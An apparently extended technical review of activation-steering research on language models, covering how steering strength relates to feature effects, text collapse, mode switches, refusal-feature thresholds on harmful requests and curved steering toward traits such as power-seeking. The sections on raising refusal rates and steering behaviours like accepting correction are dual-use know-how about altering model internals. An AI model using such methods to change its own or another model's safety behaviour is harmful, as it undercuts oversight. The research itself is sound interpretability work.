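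*Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”* (Durmus and colleagues, 2024) shows how Claude completed "I asked the nurse a question, and" at different settings of the gender feature. Without steering, it offered six endings, some with "he" and some with "she". At 5, it wrote one ending with "she" and explained that nursing has historically been a female-dominated field. At 12, outside the useful range, it could still write mostly normal English, but it had lost track of the task and talked about women in elementary teaching instead of the nurse.

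The appendix also reports a test of prompts, in which the more strongly worded prompt had less effect. Telling the model that it generally opposed abortion produced 83% anti-abortion answers, while telling it that it was strongly against abortion in all circumstances produced 68%.

### Half the length of the activation

Louapre measured a full response curve for the Eiffel Tower feature in Llama 3.1 8B. A judge model rated the answers to 50 prompts on a scale from 0 to 2 for whether they mentioned the tower, followed the instruction and were fluent.

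| Coefficient | Mentions of the tower | Instruction following and fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | None | Nearly normal |
| 5 to 10 | Increase | Drop abruptly |
| Above 10 | Decrease again | Fall towards zero |

The main change came at coefficients of 7 to 9, about half the typical length of the activation at that layer. At high coefficients the model wrote "E E E E E". Louapre judged 8.5 to be the best setting, which is 1.8 times the feature's highest recorded activation. At that setting, the average scores were about 0.75 for mentioning the tower, 1.5 for following the instruction and 1.0 for fluency.

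A larger test at 8.5, with 400 prompts, gave average scores of 1.03, 1.35 and 0.78, but more than half of the answers scored zero on at least one of the three criteria. Louapre also computed the harmonic mean of the three scores for each answer, and this averaged only 0.44. The harmonic mean is zero if any score is zero and at least 1 otherwise, so at most 44% of the answers can have avoided a zero. The three averages alone would wrongly suggest that a typical answer was mediocre but usable on all three criteria.

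The right coefficient also depended on the prompt. When asked "Who are you?", the model described itself as a large metal structure at a coefficient of 8 and produced gibberish at 11. When the model was asked for business ideas, steering had no obvious effect at 8, but the response clearly mentioned the tower at 11.

None of the three scores measures accuracy. In a conversation quoted in AI Weirdness' *Get working on your April Fools Eiffel Tower*, the steered model gave its height as 50 metres, but the real Eiffel Tower is about 330 metres tall.

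### Why whole answers change abruptly

The normalisation steps inside the model act too gradually to explain so sharp a change. If the activation is perpendicular to the feature's direction, normalisation reduces the part that carries the prompt to 87% of its size at a coefficient of 8.5 and to 81% at 11.

A more likely explanation is that an answer contains hundreds of tokens and the model writes each of them in light of the earlier ones. Suppose each token has a chance $q$ of starting a derailment from which the answer never recovers. The chance that an answer of $n$ tokens derails is then

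$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

For 256 tokens, the limit in Louapre's sweep, this probability is 2.5% when $q$ is 0.01%, 23% when $q$ is 0.1%, and 92% when $q$ is 1%. Each tenfold increase in $q$ adds about 2.3 to the log-odds of $q$. So most answers can go from intact to ruined while $q$ stays at or below 1%, and the change would be hard to detect in an experiment on single tokens.

If this is right, longer answers should change at lower coefficients. Louapre's larger test allowed 512 tokens, and at the same coefficient its answers mentioned the tower more often and were less fluent than those in the sweep. This fits the prediction, although the prompts were different and the sweep was noisy.

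Steering with averaged vectors produces a similar rise and fall. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered the same layer of the same model toward 50 behaviours, including personality traits and impersonations of pirates and public figures. On average, the trait score peaked at a low to moderate coefficient and then fell. Coherence and relevance fell steadily from the start, though over part of the range the trait score rose by more than they fell. A few behaviours, mostly about formatting, kept benefiting from stronger steering.

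The share of valid answers can fall quickly as steering strength increases. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), at least 88% of answers were valid in every category up to a strength of 2, but fewer than 68% were valid at a strength of 4. The strength at which one model's output degrades is a poor guide to another's. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reports that steering worked best at 2,000 in a Gemma model, while some vectors already degraded a Qwen model's output at 500.

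A curve can fall without the text collapsing. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) distinguishes breakdown from a mode switch, in which the response changes direction while the text stays coherent.

### Clamping, and steering several features

Louapre then clamped the feature to 8.5 instead of adding 8.5. The model mentioned the tower more often, with no loss of fluency or instruction following. AxBench had found that adding worked better than clamping for Gemma models, so the advantage of clamping may depend on the model or the concept.

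Louapre suggests that clamping may help by preventing the overshoot that adding causes once the model has begun to write about the tower. Louapre also suggests that clamping may counteract "suppressor" features, which work against the steering. This second explanation fits less well, because clamping never pushes harder than adding does if it uses the SAE's reading of the feature, which can't be negative. Lowering the sampling temperature and penalising repeated tokens also improved fluency.

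Steering more features helped surprisingly little in Louapre's experiments. Louapre found 19 features for the Eiffel Tower across seven layers and used an automatic search to set the coefficients, first for two features and then for eight. Fluency and instruction following improved, but mentions of the tower fell slightly, so the combined score barely changed. The features may be redundant, or the search may have missed better settings because the data were so noisy. CorrSteer, however, raised refusals only when it steered features in many layers. The results may differ because CorrSteer's coefficients were close to natural activations, whereas Louapre's single-feature steering was already near the point of collapse.

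About 20% of prompts still failed on at least one criterion, apparently even after these improvements.

### Why Claude tolerated larger multiples

Golden Gate Claude still wrote fluent text with its feature held at ten times its maximum activation, but Llama answered "Who are you?" with gibberish at a steering strength of 11, only 2.3 times the maximum.

Clamping a feature instead of adding to it explains little of this difference. Adding ten times the maximum to a fully active feature would bring it to eleven times the maximum, only a tenth higher than clamping it at ten times the maximum.

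The unit could explain much more. The Eiffel Tower feature's maximum is 32% of the length of Llama's activation, so ten times the maximum would be more than three times as long as the activation. If Claude's answers also change at about half the activation's length, the bridge feature's maximum would have to be about 5% of that length. That figure isn't implausible for an SAE that divides each activation among up to 300 features. If 300 perpendicular features of equal size made up the whole activation, each would have 6% of its length. A feature's maximum would normally be well above its average share, so this calculation shows only that 5% is a reasonable size.

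Part of the gap may also come from different standards. In Anthropic's tests, ability declined beyond a factor of 5, so Golden Gate Claude was probably outside the useful range by that measure, although the bridge feature was not among the 29 features tested. Golden Gate Claude was good at talking about the bridge but bad at almost everything else. Claude's limit of 5 is less than three times Louapre's best setting of 1.8.

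Model size may also affect how a model responds to steering. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered five models with SAE features unrelated to the question, such as a feature for body positions when the question was about probability. Llama 3.3 70B sometimes broke off with remarks like "Wait, I made a mistake!" and started again while the steering was still on. It gave a better second attempt in 3.8% of its answers, compared with less than 1% for the four smaller models.

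This is weak evidence that size protects a model, because such recoveries are too rare to explain a severalfold difference in tolerance. McKenzie and colleagues also steered the 70B model 41% of the way through its layers and the others 48 to 62% of the way through, which left the 70B model more layers to correct the error. They say they can't separate the effects of size, architecture and training.

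The forum post *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports that pushes Claude tolerates seem to break even this much larger Llama model. This points against model size as the main explanation for how large a push a model can tolerate. Anthropic's training could explain the difference, but so could the different units used to measure the pushes.

### How large a push each feature needs

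Louapre measured the threshold of one feature, while Khan and colleagues measured refusal thresholds for more than a thousand. They chose features that were more active on harmful requests than on neutral text and that changed the model's output when clamped. They then gave models 100 harmful requests and raised each feature's coefficient through 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 and 20. A feature's threshold was the first coefficient at which the refusal rate was at least 10 percentage points above normal.

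They also measured how crowded each feature is, as the average cosine similarity between its decoder direction and the 50 nearest ones in the dictionary. A push along one direction also moves the activation along similar directions. If the neighbours promote refusal too, a smaller push should be enough, so the correlation between crowding and threshold should be negative.

| Model and layer | Features tested | Never reached 10 points | Median threshold | Rank correlation, features that reached it | Rank correlation, all features |
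|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 100 | 12% | 3 | −0.29 | −0.21 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20, larger dictionary | 100 | 11% | 3 | −0.44 | −0.39 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 22 | 100 | 27% | 3 | −0.51 | −0.22 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 75 | 3% | 3 | −0.55 | −0.52 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 36 | 100 | 46% | 5 | −0.33 | −0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 300 | 0% | 5 | −0.19 | −0.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 23 | 300 | 0% | 5 | −0.22 | −0.22 |

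The thresholds were fairly similar within a layer. In the first row, 87 of the 88 features that reached the target did so at 2, 3 or 5. The grid is too coarse to compare them more precisely, because a feature that needs 3.1 and one that needs 4.9 are both recorded as 5.

Khan and colleagues call the 9B model "dramatically more steerable" than the 2B model at layer 20. More of the 9B model's features reached the target, but those that did needed a higher coefficient on average (4.25, compared with 3.39 for the 2B model). Layer 20 is about halfway through the 9B model but more than three-quarters of the way through the 2B model, so the differences could be due to depth as well as model size.

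Khan and colleagues left layer 24 of the 2B model out of their main analysis because so much of the steered text collapsed. Among the 54 features that reached the target at that layer, crowding had no clear relation to the threshold. Khan and colleagues attribute the collapse to the length of the activation, which was about 188 at layer 24 and 75 at layer 22, so the same coefficient moved the activation about 2.5 times as far. This implies that their coefficients scale with the activation's length, which their steering formula doesn't show. It is therefore unclear what raw distance a coefficient of 3 represents.

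Crowding predicts only roughly which features are easier to steer, and it is more useful for ranking features than for choosing a coefficient. Together with two related measures, it separated features with thresholds of 3 or less from harder ones with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.82 (chance is 0.5). The same measures explained at most 7% of the variance in threshold size on features left out of the fit, and in two Gemma conditions they did worse than always predicting the average. The coarse grid may be partly responsible.

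The headline correlation of −0.55 also leaves out the features that never reached the target. Someone choosing a feature in advance doesn't know which features will fail, so the last column, which includes them, is the relevant one. At layer 22 of the 2B model, including them weakens the correlation from −0.51 to −0.22.

Khan and colleagues tested their explanation by checking whether each feature's neighbours point toward refusal. In the 9B model at layer 20, the neighbours of easily steered features were 3.4 times as aligned with refusal as those of features that were hard to steer. But Khan and colleagues defined the refusal direction as the average of the selected features' directions, so a feature in the middle of the group would tend to have aligned neighbours even if the explanation were wrong.

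Qwen3 8B was an exception. Its more crowded features were less likely to reach the target, and among those that did, crowding was unrelated to the threshold. Khan and colleagues attribute this to the BatchTopK method used to train the SAE, but the Llama SAE was also a BatchTopK SAE and showed the usual relation.

The response to a small change may also predict the threshold. For the larger dictionary, the change in refusals at a coefficient of 1 correlated with the threshold at −0.34, compared with −0.44 for crowding. This is consistent with gradients predicting small effects well, because the refusal rate counts only actual refusals and misses prompts that have moved partway toward refusing. With 100 prompts, small changes in the rate are also hard to distinguish from noise.

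All these thresholds depend on a classifier that looks for phrases such as "I cannot". Of the responses it labelled as refusals, 97.9% were refusals, but it caught only 57.5% of all actual refusals. If it misses the same share at every coefficient, a measured rise of 10 points corresponds to a true rise of about 17, and the true thresholds for a 10-point rise are lower than those reported. Khan and colleagues conclude that the true link with crowding is probably stronger too, but this follows only if the missed refusals are unrelated to crowding. If some features mainly produce polite refusals without the usual phrases, the measured link could be either too strong or too weak.

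The classifier performed worst when steering was strong, agreeing with an independent judge on 60% of answers at a coefficient of 10 and 50% at 20. It counts gibberish as compliance, so a feature that causes both refusal and collapse could appear not to cause refusal, even though Khan and colleagues filtered out the most obviously broken answers.

### Prompts that don't respond or move the wrong way

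A threshold based on a refusal rate describes the average prompt. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) looked at individual prompts. Braun steered Llama 2 7B with averaged vectors on 36 sets of two-choice questions about behaviours such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. For each of 500 test questions per set, Braun compared the logit difference between the two answers with and without steering.

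The average effect over all sets was in the intended direction, but steering made the intended answer less likely on about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across sets. Sampling noise can't explain these reversed effects, because Braun read the logits directly.

An average can easily hide such reversals. If steering adds 2 to the log-odds on two-thirds of the prompts and subtracts 1 on the rest, the average gain is 1. If each prompt's effect were proportional to the coefficient, increasing the coefficient would raise the average in a straight line while lowering the log-odds further on the remaining third.

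Braun tried seven kinds of training prompt, with and without instructions and worked examples, but none solved the problem or was clearly best. Steering was more reliable for behaviours where the pairs of examples differed in a consistent direction. Braun concludes that some behaviours aren't well represented by a single direction, which would mean the failures come more from the model than from the data. SAE features come from a different procedure, so the share of prompts they steer the wrong way could be higher or lower.

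For some prompts, steering has no useful range, because a change large enough to have an effect also degrades the text. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), about a quarter of prompts showed no meaningful change at normal strengths. A strength of 8 almost always moved the logit difference, but the model's answers were then often incoherent or off-topic.

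### How sharp thresholds average into a smooth curve

Suppose, as an invented example, that ten prompts have different thresholds. The first starts to produce the intended behaviour at a coefficient of 1, the second at 2, and so on up to 10. The text generated from each prompt collapses when the coefficient is 6 above that prompt's threshold.

| Coefficient | Unchanged | Intended behaviour | Collapsed |
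|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 8 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 10 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 12 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| 14 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| 16 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

As the coefficient increases from 0 to 6, the rate of the intended behaviour rises linearly, although no individual prompt responds proportionally. The rate then levels off and falls smoothly, much as Taimeskhanov and colleagues predict for the probabilities of single tokens, but for a different reason. Each of the ten prompts has a range of coefficients that works, but the ranges differ enough that no single coefficient works for more than six prompts.

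Steered answers tend to be either mainly on topic or completely derailed, as most were in McKenzie and colleagues' experiments. They set each feature's strength so that answers would average 30 out of 100 for staying on the question, compared with about 90 for unsteered answers. If a third of the answers scored 90 and the rest scored zero, they would average 30. This split may come partly from chance, since the average also covers different random samples for the same prompt.

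Averaging over features can understate the effect of steering if every feature is given the same strength. When McKenzie and colleagues used one strength for all features, Llama 3.3 70B restarted its answer in at most 2.7% of cases, compared with 7.4% when they set the strength for each feature separately. The shared strength was so high for some features that the model produced gibberish, and too low for others to have much effect.

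Repeated samples could show whether a smooth curve reflects a gradual response on each question or sharp thresholds that vary between questions. At the point where half of all answers show the behaviour, a gradual response would give each question a probability near 50%, so ten answers to the same question would typically divide about evenly. With sharp thresholds, all ten would usually agree, showing the behaviour on some questions and not on others. Anthropic sampled ten answers per question at every setting, so its data could distinguish the two, but the published curves show only averages.

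## When a stronger push produces a different behaviour

In the cases so far, a larger coefficient strengthened the effect, weakened it, or broke the text. Researchers have also found cases where it seems to produce a different behaviour. If that happens while the text is still readable, steering can fail even the weakest of the five tests of proportionality, which requires only that the effect keep a consistent sign, and broken text can't explain the failure.

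### A disclaimer feature that produced contemplation

The best-documented example among SAE features comes from *Pairwise matrices for sparse autoencoders*, in which Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) steered Qwen3-1.7B, a small chat model. They asked it introspective questions, such as what fascinates it, and practical ones about recipes and car repair. Then they looked for features much more active in the introspective answers. One was most active in answers that opened with phrases like "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions", so they labelled it "AI self-disclaimer".

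They added multiples of the feature's decoder direction at every token in layer 20 and asked the model eight questions about its identity, such as "Are you sentient?". Each row below covers 96 answers. Word variety is the number of distinct words divided by the total number of words, relative to unsteered answers. An answer counts as intact if it has normal word variety and never repeats a sequence of five words.

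| Coefficient | Answers with a disclaimer | Caught by repetition check | Word variety | Intact answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1000 | 3.1% | 10.4% | 0.58 | 29.2% |
| −500 | 72.9% | 0% | 0.94 | 89.6% |
| 0 | 87.5% | 0% | 1.00 | 92.7% |
| 500 | 34.4% | 0% | 0.46 | 12.5% |
| 1000 | 0% | 2.1% | 0.16 | 0% |

Adding a disclaimer feature at a strength of 500 made the model write far fewer disclaimers than before, though it should have written at least as many. The model instead wrote lines like "I am deep in contemplation and introspection", and words typical of introspection rose from 0.62 to 15.2 per hundred words.

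For comparison, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered two more features and counted the answers that contained philosophical words such as "consciousness" or "existence".

| Coefficient | Feature for humans, art and expression | Feature for metaphysical questions |
|---|---|---|
| −1000 | 0% | 2.8% |
| −500 | 9.7% | 18.1% |
| 0 | 50.0% | 48.6% |
| 500 | 98.6% | 51.4% |
| 1000 | 91.7% | 1.4% |

The art feature's effect is almost monotonic, and its small drop at the highest setting coincides with a few broken answers. The metaphysics feature's curve also rises and falls, but at a setting of 1000 the repetition check flagged 88.9% of its answers, which were word loops or nonsense. A new behaviour and a breakdown can therefore produce curves of the same shape, and telling them apart requires reading the answers.

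The contemplative voice may also be less surprising than the feature's original label suggests. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen later gave Claude Opus 4.7 the answers on which the disclaimer feature was most active, without that label. In two separate runs, it described them as introspective reflection and didn't mention disclaimers. If that description is the better label, the contemplation at 500 is a stronger form of what the feature already represented, and the disclaimers disappeared because they had only accompanied it.

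### What the usual checks missed

The repetition check flags an answer that is shorter than 20 characters, repeats one word six times in a row, or contains 21 identical characters in a row. It does not flag text that repeats whole phrases, as most of the contemplative answers did at a strength of 500, often with the word "ponder". The first version of the paper relied on this check and described the new voice as fluent. The revised version added the measure of word variety and reports that only 12 of the 96 answers were intact.

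Another common check measures how surprising the steered text is to the unsteered model, on the assumption that broken text is surprising. Here it ranked the texts the wrong way round, because recycled phrases are easier to predict than a real change of voice. One feature made the model write scraps of a disclaimer separated by commas, and this text was only about 1.3 times as surprising as normal, while the contemplative answers were 6.8 times as surprising. With the limit of 2 that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen had set in advance, the check would accept the scraps and reject the contemplative answers.

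They then screened 50 Qwen features for mode switches in coherent text, using 12,000 answers. Their rule flagged only the feature that produced the scraps. A second search ranked answers by how far their vocabulary had shifted. Reviewers who were instructed to reject by default called all ten top candidates degenerate. The contemplative answers ranked second, so this verdict appears to cover the paper's main example.

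The screen doesn't show that mode switches are rare. It tested whether a feature's characteristic words became less common, so it could not have found the one known case, the disclaimer feature, whose characteristic words became more common. Any coefficient large enough to change Qwen's voice also seems to make it repeat phrases, which leaves little coherent text in which to find a switch. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen therefore don't estimate how common switches are.

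### The same test on Gemma

Gemma 2 2B has a feature with a similar label, for AI disclaimers and comparisons with humans. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen asked three introspective questions and collected 36 answers at each coefficient. They also counted answers that mainly used "we" instead of "I".

| Coefficient | Answers with a disclaimer | Answers written as "we" | Caught by repetition check |
|---|---|---|---|
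| −400 | 2.8% | 100% | 13.9% |
| −200 | 61.1% | 100% | 0% |
| −100 | 77.8% | 86.1% | 0% |
| 0 | 97.2% | 5.6% | 0% |
| 200 | 97.2% | 0% | 0% |
| 400 | 55.6% | 0% | 13.9% |

The text was much better than Qwen's. At −200, word variety was 98% of normal and 88.9% of the answers were intact. Steering also revealed that subtracting the feature makes the model speak as a group, which nothing in the feature's label suggests.

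This is a clean mode switch, as Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen classify it, only in the sense that the text is coherent. Between −200 and 200, both measures are monotonic. Disclaimers became less common when the feature was subtracted, as expected of a disclaimer feature, and they fell on the positive side only at 400, where word variety was about half of normal. Every answer at −200 used "we" and 61.1% still contained a disclaimer, so most answers combined the new voice with a disclaimer. Gemma's feature produces good text without reversing its effect, whereas the effect of Qwen's feature does reverse, but mostly in damaged text.

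### Three features at once, and random pushes of equal size

A push can also damage the words of a text while leaving its layout intact. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested the unit directions of three Qwen features, for disclaimers, philosophy of mind, and wonder. Subtracting 500 times one of them left practical answers intact, but subtracting 500 times the sum of all three sometimes produced text that kept the layout of a recipe and replaced the content with invented words, such as "BASIC TOMOATO SOUP RECIOPLEY".

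Equal coefficients are not equal pushes here. The sum of the three directions has a length of 1.91, so a coefficient of 500 moves the activation by 956. A fairer comparison is with one feature at −1000, or with a random direction at −1000. All of these made the activation 1.5 to 1.6 times as long and turned it to a cosine of 0.64 with the original. The study also matched pushes in this way on Gemma and Llama 3.1 8B:

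| Model and push | Measure | Three features | One feature | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, subtracting | Answers with placeholder text | 9.7% | 1.1% | 0.25% |
| Gemma, adding | Practical answers caught by repetition check | 58.3% | Not tested | 1.7% |
| Llama, subtracting | Practical answers caught by repetition check | 20.8% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Llama, adding | Word variety in practical answers | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.94 |

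Random directions did far less of this damage at the same distance, so distance alone doesn't determine the outcome. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's own data show that magnitude does matter, although they write that the loss of coherence depends on the pattern of the push and not on its magnitude. When they added the same three Qwen features instead of subtracting them, the repetition check caught no answers at 500 and all of them at 1000. On Qwen, the random directions triggered the repetition check more often than the three features did (8.5% against 4.2%), so the features differed there in the placeholder text they produced, not in the total amount of damage.

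Whether combining features has an effect beyond the extra distance is less certain. The Qwen figures come from 7 of 72 answers for three features and 1 of 90 for one, and the confidence intervals overlap slightly. On Llama, subtracting one feature over the same distance did about as much harm as subtracting three. The choice of features does seem to matter. Five other sets of three Qwen features, matched for distance, never produced placeholder text in 360 answers, though they damaged the text in other ways.

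Comparing one feature with several at the same coefficient can be misleading, because adding features together makes the total change larger. With all three features at 500, 32 of 36 practical answers contained philosophical words, compared with none of 45 with the philosophy feature alone at 500. With the philosophy feature alone at 1000, which is roughly the same total change as the three together, 25 of 45 answers contained them, so much of the difference at 500 came from the size of the change.

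### One vector for four tasks

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen came across their switch in a learned feature, whereas Hewitt set out to build one. In the first of two experiments, Hewitt trained a single direction $v$ together with four coefficients, so that adding $\alpha_1 v$ steers the model toward one task, $\alpha_2 v$ toward another, and so on. One of the four tasks is to answer with negative sentiment. In the second experiment, adding $v_1$ steers the model toward one task and adding $v_2$ toward another, but adding their sum steers it toward an unrelated third.

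Hewitt trained these vectors by gradient descent, repeatedly adjusting their entries to make the desired example answers more probable. The training objective also includes a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Such a penalty normally keeps the steered model's output close to the original model's.

The experiments are counterexamples to the two claims that Olah distinguished. Making a vector longer turned one task into another, so the length of a vector does not always represent the intensity of one feature. The sum of $v_1$ and $v_2$ did not produce both of their tasks, so adding vectors does not always combine their features.

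Hewitt also takes the results as evidence that the network processes these directions in a highly non-linear way. That doesn't follow from the change of task alone, because behaviours compete with one another. Suppose a model chooses between an ordinary answer and four tasks, and each option's logit changes along a straight line:

| Option | Change per unit | Logit at 0 | At 1 | At 2 | At 3 | At 4 |
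|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 0 | **0** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Task 1 | 10 | −5 | **5** | 15 | 25 | 35 |
| Task 2 | 20 | −20 | 0 | **20** | 40 | 60 |
| Task 3 | 30 | −45 | −15 | 15 | **45** | 75 |
| Task 4 | 40 | −80 | −40 | 0 | 40 | **80** |

At every coefficient shown, the leading option is at least 5 ahead and has a probability of about 99%. The same direction therefore selects a different task at each of the four strengths, even though all the log-odds are exactly linear. This is the earlier example of *fog* and *bridge* with more options.

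The second experiment has a linear counterpart too. Suppose the ordinary answer starts with a score of 5 and three tasks start at 0. $v_1$ adds 15 to task 1 and 10 to task 3, while $v_2$ adds 15 to task 2 and 10 to task 3. Alone, $v_1$ selects task 1 and $v_2$ selects task 2, each by 15 to 10. Together they give the three tasks scores of 15, 15 and 20, so they select task 3.

Real answers contain many tokens and the later layers are not linear, so Hewitt may well be right about the processing. Measuring the log-odds of each task at coefficients between the four trained ones would test this. Either way, the experiments show that a coefficient does not always measure the intensity of a single behaviour.

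### Are trained vectors natural?

One objection is that Hewitt's vectors are artificial. A steering vector has thousands of entries, and training adjusted them to produce exactly this odd behaviour. The behaviour might result from how the network handles strange inputs and provide no evidence about the features it normally uses.

Hewitt anticipates the objection that vectors trained by gradient descent are less natural than SAE directions or differences between average activations, and rejects it because averages in a high-dimensional space are odd objects too. The trained vectors also steer better while preserving the quality of the text. Hewitt argues that anyone who thinks naturalness matters should define it formally and show that the definition excludes these counterexamples.

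The point about steering better is the weaker part of this reply, because the objection is about what the model represents, and a vector can steer a model well without matching anything the model represents. The demand for a definition is fair, and one possible definition is that an intervention is natural only if it keeps a feature within the range of activations recorded on ordinary text. This fits Olah's claim about intensity, which covers only natural activations. The definition is easy to apply to an SAE feature, which has such a record, but a vector trained only for steering has none.

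The disclaimer feature is relevant to the dispute because nobody trained it to switch. Its SAE learned it by reconstructing activations, so the objection to Hewitt's vectors doesn't apply. But a coefficient of 500 probably fails the range test because it is far above natural activations. Across the whole Qwen dictionary, the largest gap in average activation between philosophical and practical answers was about 32, though single tokens can be well above the average. Subject to the reservations about damaged text, the case suggests that a learned feature can change its effect under a large push, but it provides no evidence that features do so at the strengths found in ordinary text.

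Other results show that steering vectors correspond only loosely to learned features. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla broke down steering vectors for 950 concepts into SAE features at five layers of Gemma 2 2B. If the vectors encode their concepts, the matching features should be among the largest components, but they were in the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time. This could mean that the vectors work in some other way, or that the SAE's labels poorly describe what its features do, so either side of the dispute can cite the result.

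A stronger push can also change the behaviour because the vector is a mixture. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) steered two reasoning models with vectors for mathematical concepts. In the larger model, at a moderate strength, 48 of 53 vectors moved the text toward their own concept on prompts that weren't about concepts. But at high strength, vectors computed by contrasting concept text with a single collection of general mathematical text made the models write in the style of a derivation. Such a vector probably contains the concept along with whatever else separates the two sets of text, and the strength can affect which part dominates.

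Hewitt's counterexamples show that scaling can fail, though Hewitt accepts that some directions may still behave linearly. How often scaling fails for learned features is unknown. Finding out would require testing many features at a range of strengths in a model that stays coherent when steered strongly. Llama 3.1 8B looks like a better candidate than Qwen. When its top introspective feature was steered at a strength of 10, its practical answers were slightly more varied than without steering, though at 17.9 their word variety fell to 0.79.

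### A coffee feature at 5, 6 and 8

A very small change in steering strength can produce a different result. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to reproduce Anthropic's findings on Llama 3.1 8B, using a coffee feature in layer 18. At a coefficient of 2, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. At −2, it described a Brazilian part of a Swedish breakfast as "100% natural" instead of "100% Arabica coffee". Larger values were less predictable. Steering worked at 5, but it did not have the intended effect at 6 and broke the output at 8.

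Ronge and colleagues multiply the feature's own activation by a coefficient and add the result to it, so a setting of 5 makes the feature six times as strong and a setting of 6 makes it seven times as strong. The steering worked at 5 and misfired at 6, where the push was only a fifth larger. This is weaker evidence than a full response curve, because they used examples generated with a fixed random seed. A small change in the coefficient can alter an early word and thereby change the rest of the answer, so repeated samples might show a gradual shift in probability between 5 and 6.

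The feature in the title is a different one, in layer 29. Its automatic label is "references to coffee", but it responds to the letters "coff". Subtracting it strongly made the model write about lowering a casket instead of a coffin at a funeral. An experimenter who trusted the label would mistake this for a strange effect of a strong push, but it fits what the feature responds to.

### Steering along a curve

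If straight pushes go wrong because they leave the region of familiar activations, a path that bends with that region might work better. Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, built such a method. They collect activations from contrasting examples and apply kernel principal component analysis, which finds the main directions of variation after a non-linear transformation of the data. Their transformation is based on polynomials of degree two or three. In the transformed space they compute a unit vector $\hat z$ from the average of the unwanted examples to the average of the wanted ones. If $\phi$ maps an activation into that space and $\psi$ maps it approximately back, the steered activation is

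$$x' = \psi\big(\phi(x) + \alpha \hat z\big) + \big(x - \psi(\phi(x))\big)$$

The second term adds back what the mapping loses, much as Templeton and colleagues add back the SAE's error. Equal steps in $\alpha$ have the same direction and length in the transformed space, but in the model's own activation space they can differ in both. The method therefore loses the only exact proportionality in ordinary steering, which is between the coefficient and the distance moved.

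Raval and colleagues compared this with straight steering on Llama 3.2 1B and Phi-3.5-mini, using four multiple-choice behaviours and four traits in open-ended answers. The first four rows show the largest increase in the probability of the chosen behaviour, in percentage points. The remaining rows show the increase in a judge model's score out of 100.

| Behaviour or trait | Phi, straight | Phi, curved | Llama, straight | Llama, curved |
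|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting correction | 2.1 | 93.4 | 21 | 17 |
| Power-seeking | 2.9 | 14.9 | 16 | 47 |
| Self-awareness | 0.6 | 25.4 | 14 | 24 |
| Wealth-seeking | 2.3 | 6.7 | 15 | 28 |
| Excitement | 90 | 90 | 41.4 | 37.9 |
| Humour | 85 | 75 | 54.9 | 28.2 |
| Rudeness | 61 | 100 | 85.7 | 26.1 |
| Sadness | 85 | 100 | 15.4 | 19.5 |

The curved method did better than straight steering in seven of the eight multiple-choice comparisons. In open-ended answers it did better in three, worse in four and equally well in one, so the abstract's claim that it consistently outperforms straight steering is too strong. The comparison is also hard to judge because one method measures $\alpha$ in the transformed space and the other in activation space, so the same number can mean a much longer push for one of them. Straight steering barely affected Phi's multiple-choice answers but raised its trait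 scores by 61 to 90 points, which suggests that the push may have been too weak for the multiple-choice questions.

Raval and colleagues used directions from contrasting examples, not SAE features, and they did not test whether a curved push keeps producing the same behaviour as it gets stronger. An SAE feature has only a single straight decoder direction, so applying the idea to one would also require examples with and without the concept to fit the curve.

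## Off-target effects and combinations of features

Steering a feature usually changes other behaviours too. In Anthropic's tests on Claude 3 Sonnet, steering the gender-bias feature raised age bias more than gender bias. Some off-target effects occur simply because the feature directions in a dictionary overlap. Others arise only when later layers process the steered activation.

### Overlapping directions

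Suppose steering adds $\alpha d_i$ to the activation $x$, and another feature has the decoder direction $d_j$. Both directions have length one, so the activation's position along $d_j$ changes by $\alpha$ times the cosine of the angle between them:

$$d_j \cdot x' = d_j \cdot x + \alpha\,(d_j \cdot d_i) = d_j \cdot x + \alpha \cos\theta_{ij}$$

Pushing the activation by 10 along one feature's direction also moves it by 3 along any direction that has a cosine of 0.3 with the first. Khan and colleagues use this spillover to explain why features in crowded parts of a dictionary need smaller coefficients to cause refusals. The same overlap could also affect features unrelated to refusal, but Khan and colleagues left off-target effects to later work.

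Steering one feature unavoidably shifts the activation along some others too. Gemma 2 2B has a residual stream of 2,304 dimensions, and one of its standard dictionaries has 16,384 features. However the feature directions are arranged, a feature's squared cosines with all the others must add up to at least 6.1 on average. If this total were spread evenly, each feature would have a cosine of about 0.02 with every other feature, so moving the activation by 100 along one feature would shift it by about 2 along each of the others.

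Doubling the coefficient doubles the movement along both the target feature's direction and a neighbouring feature's direction, so the ratio between them stays the same. However, the encoder has a threshold, and the neighbouring feature stays off until the change is large enough to cross it. A small change can therefore steer the target feature without activating the neighbouring one.

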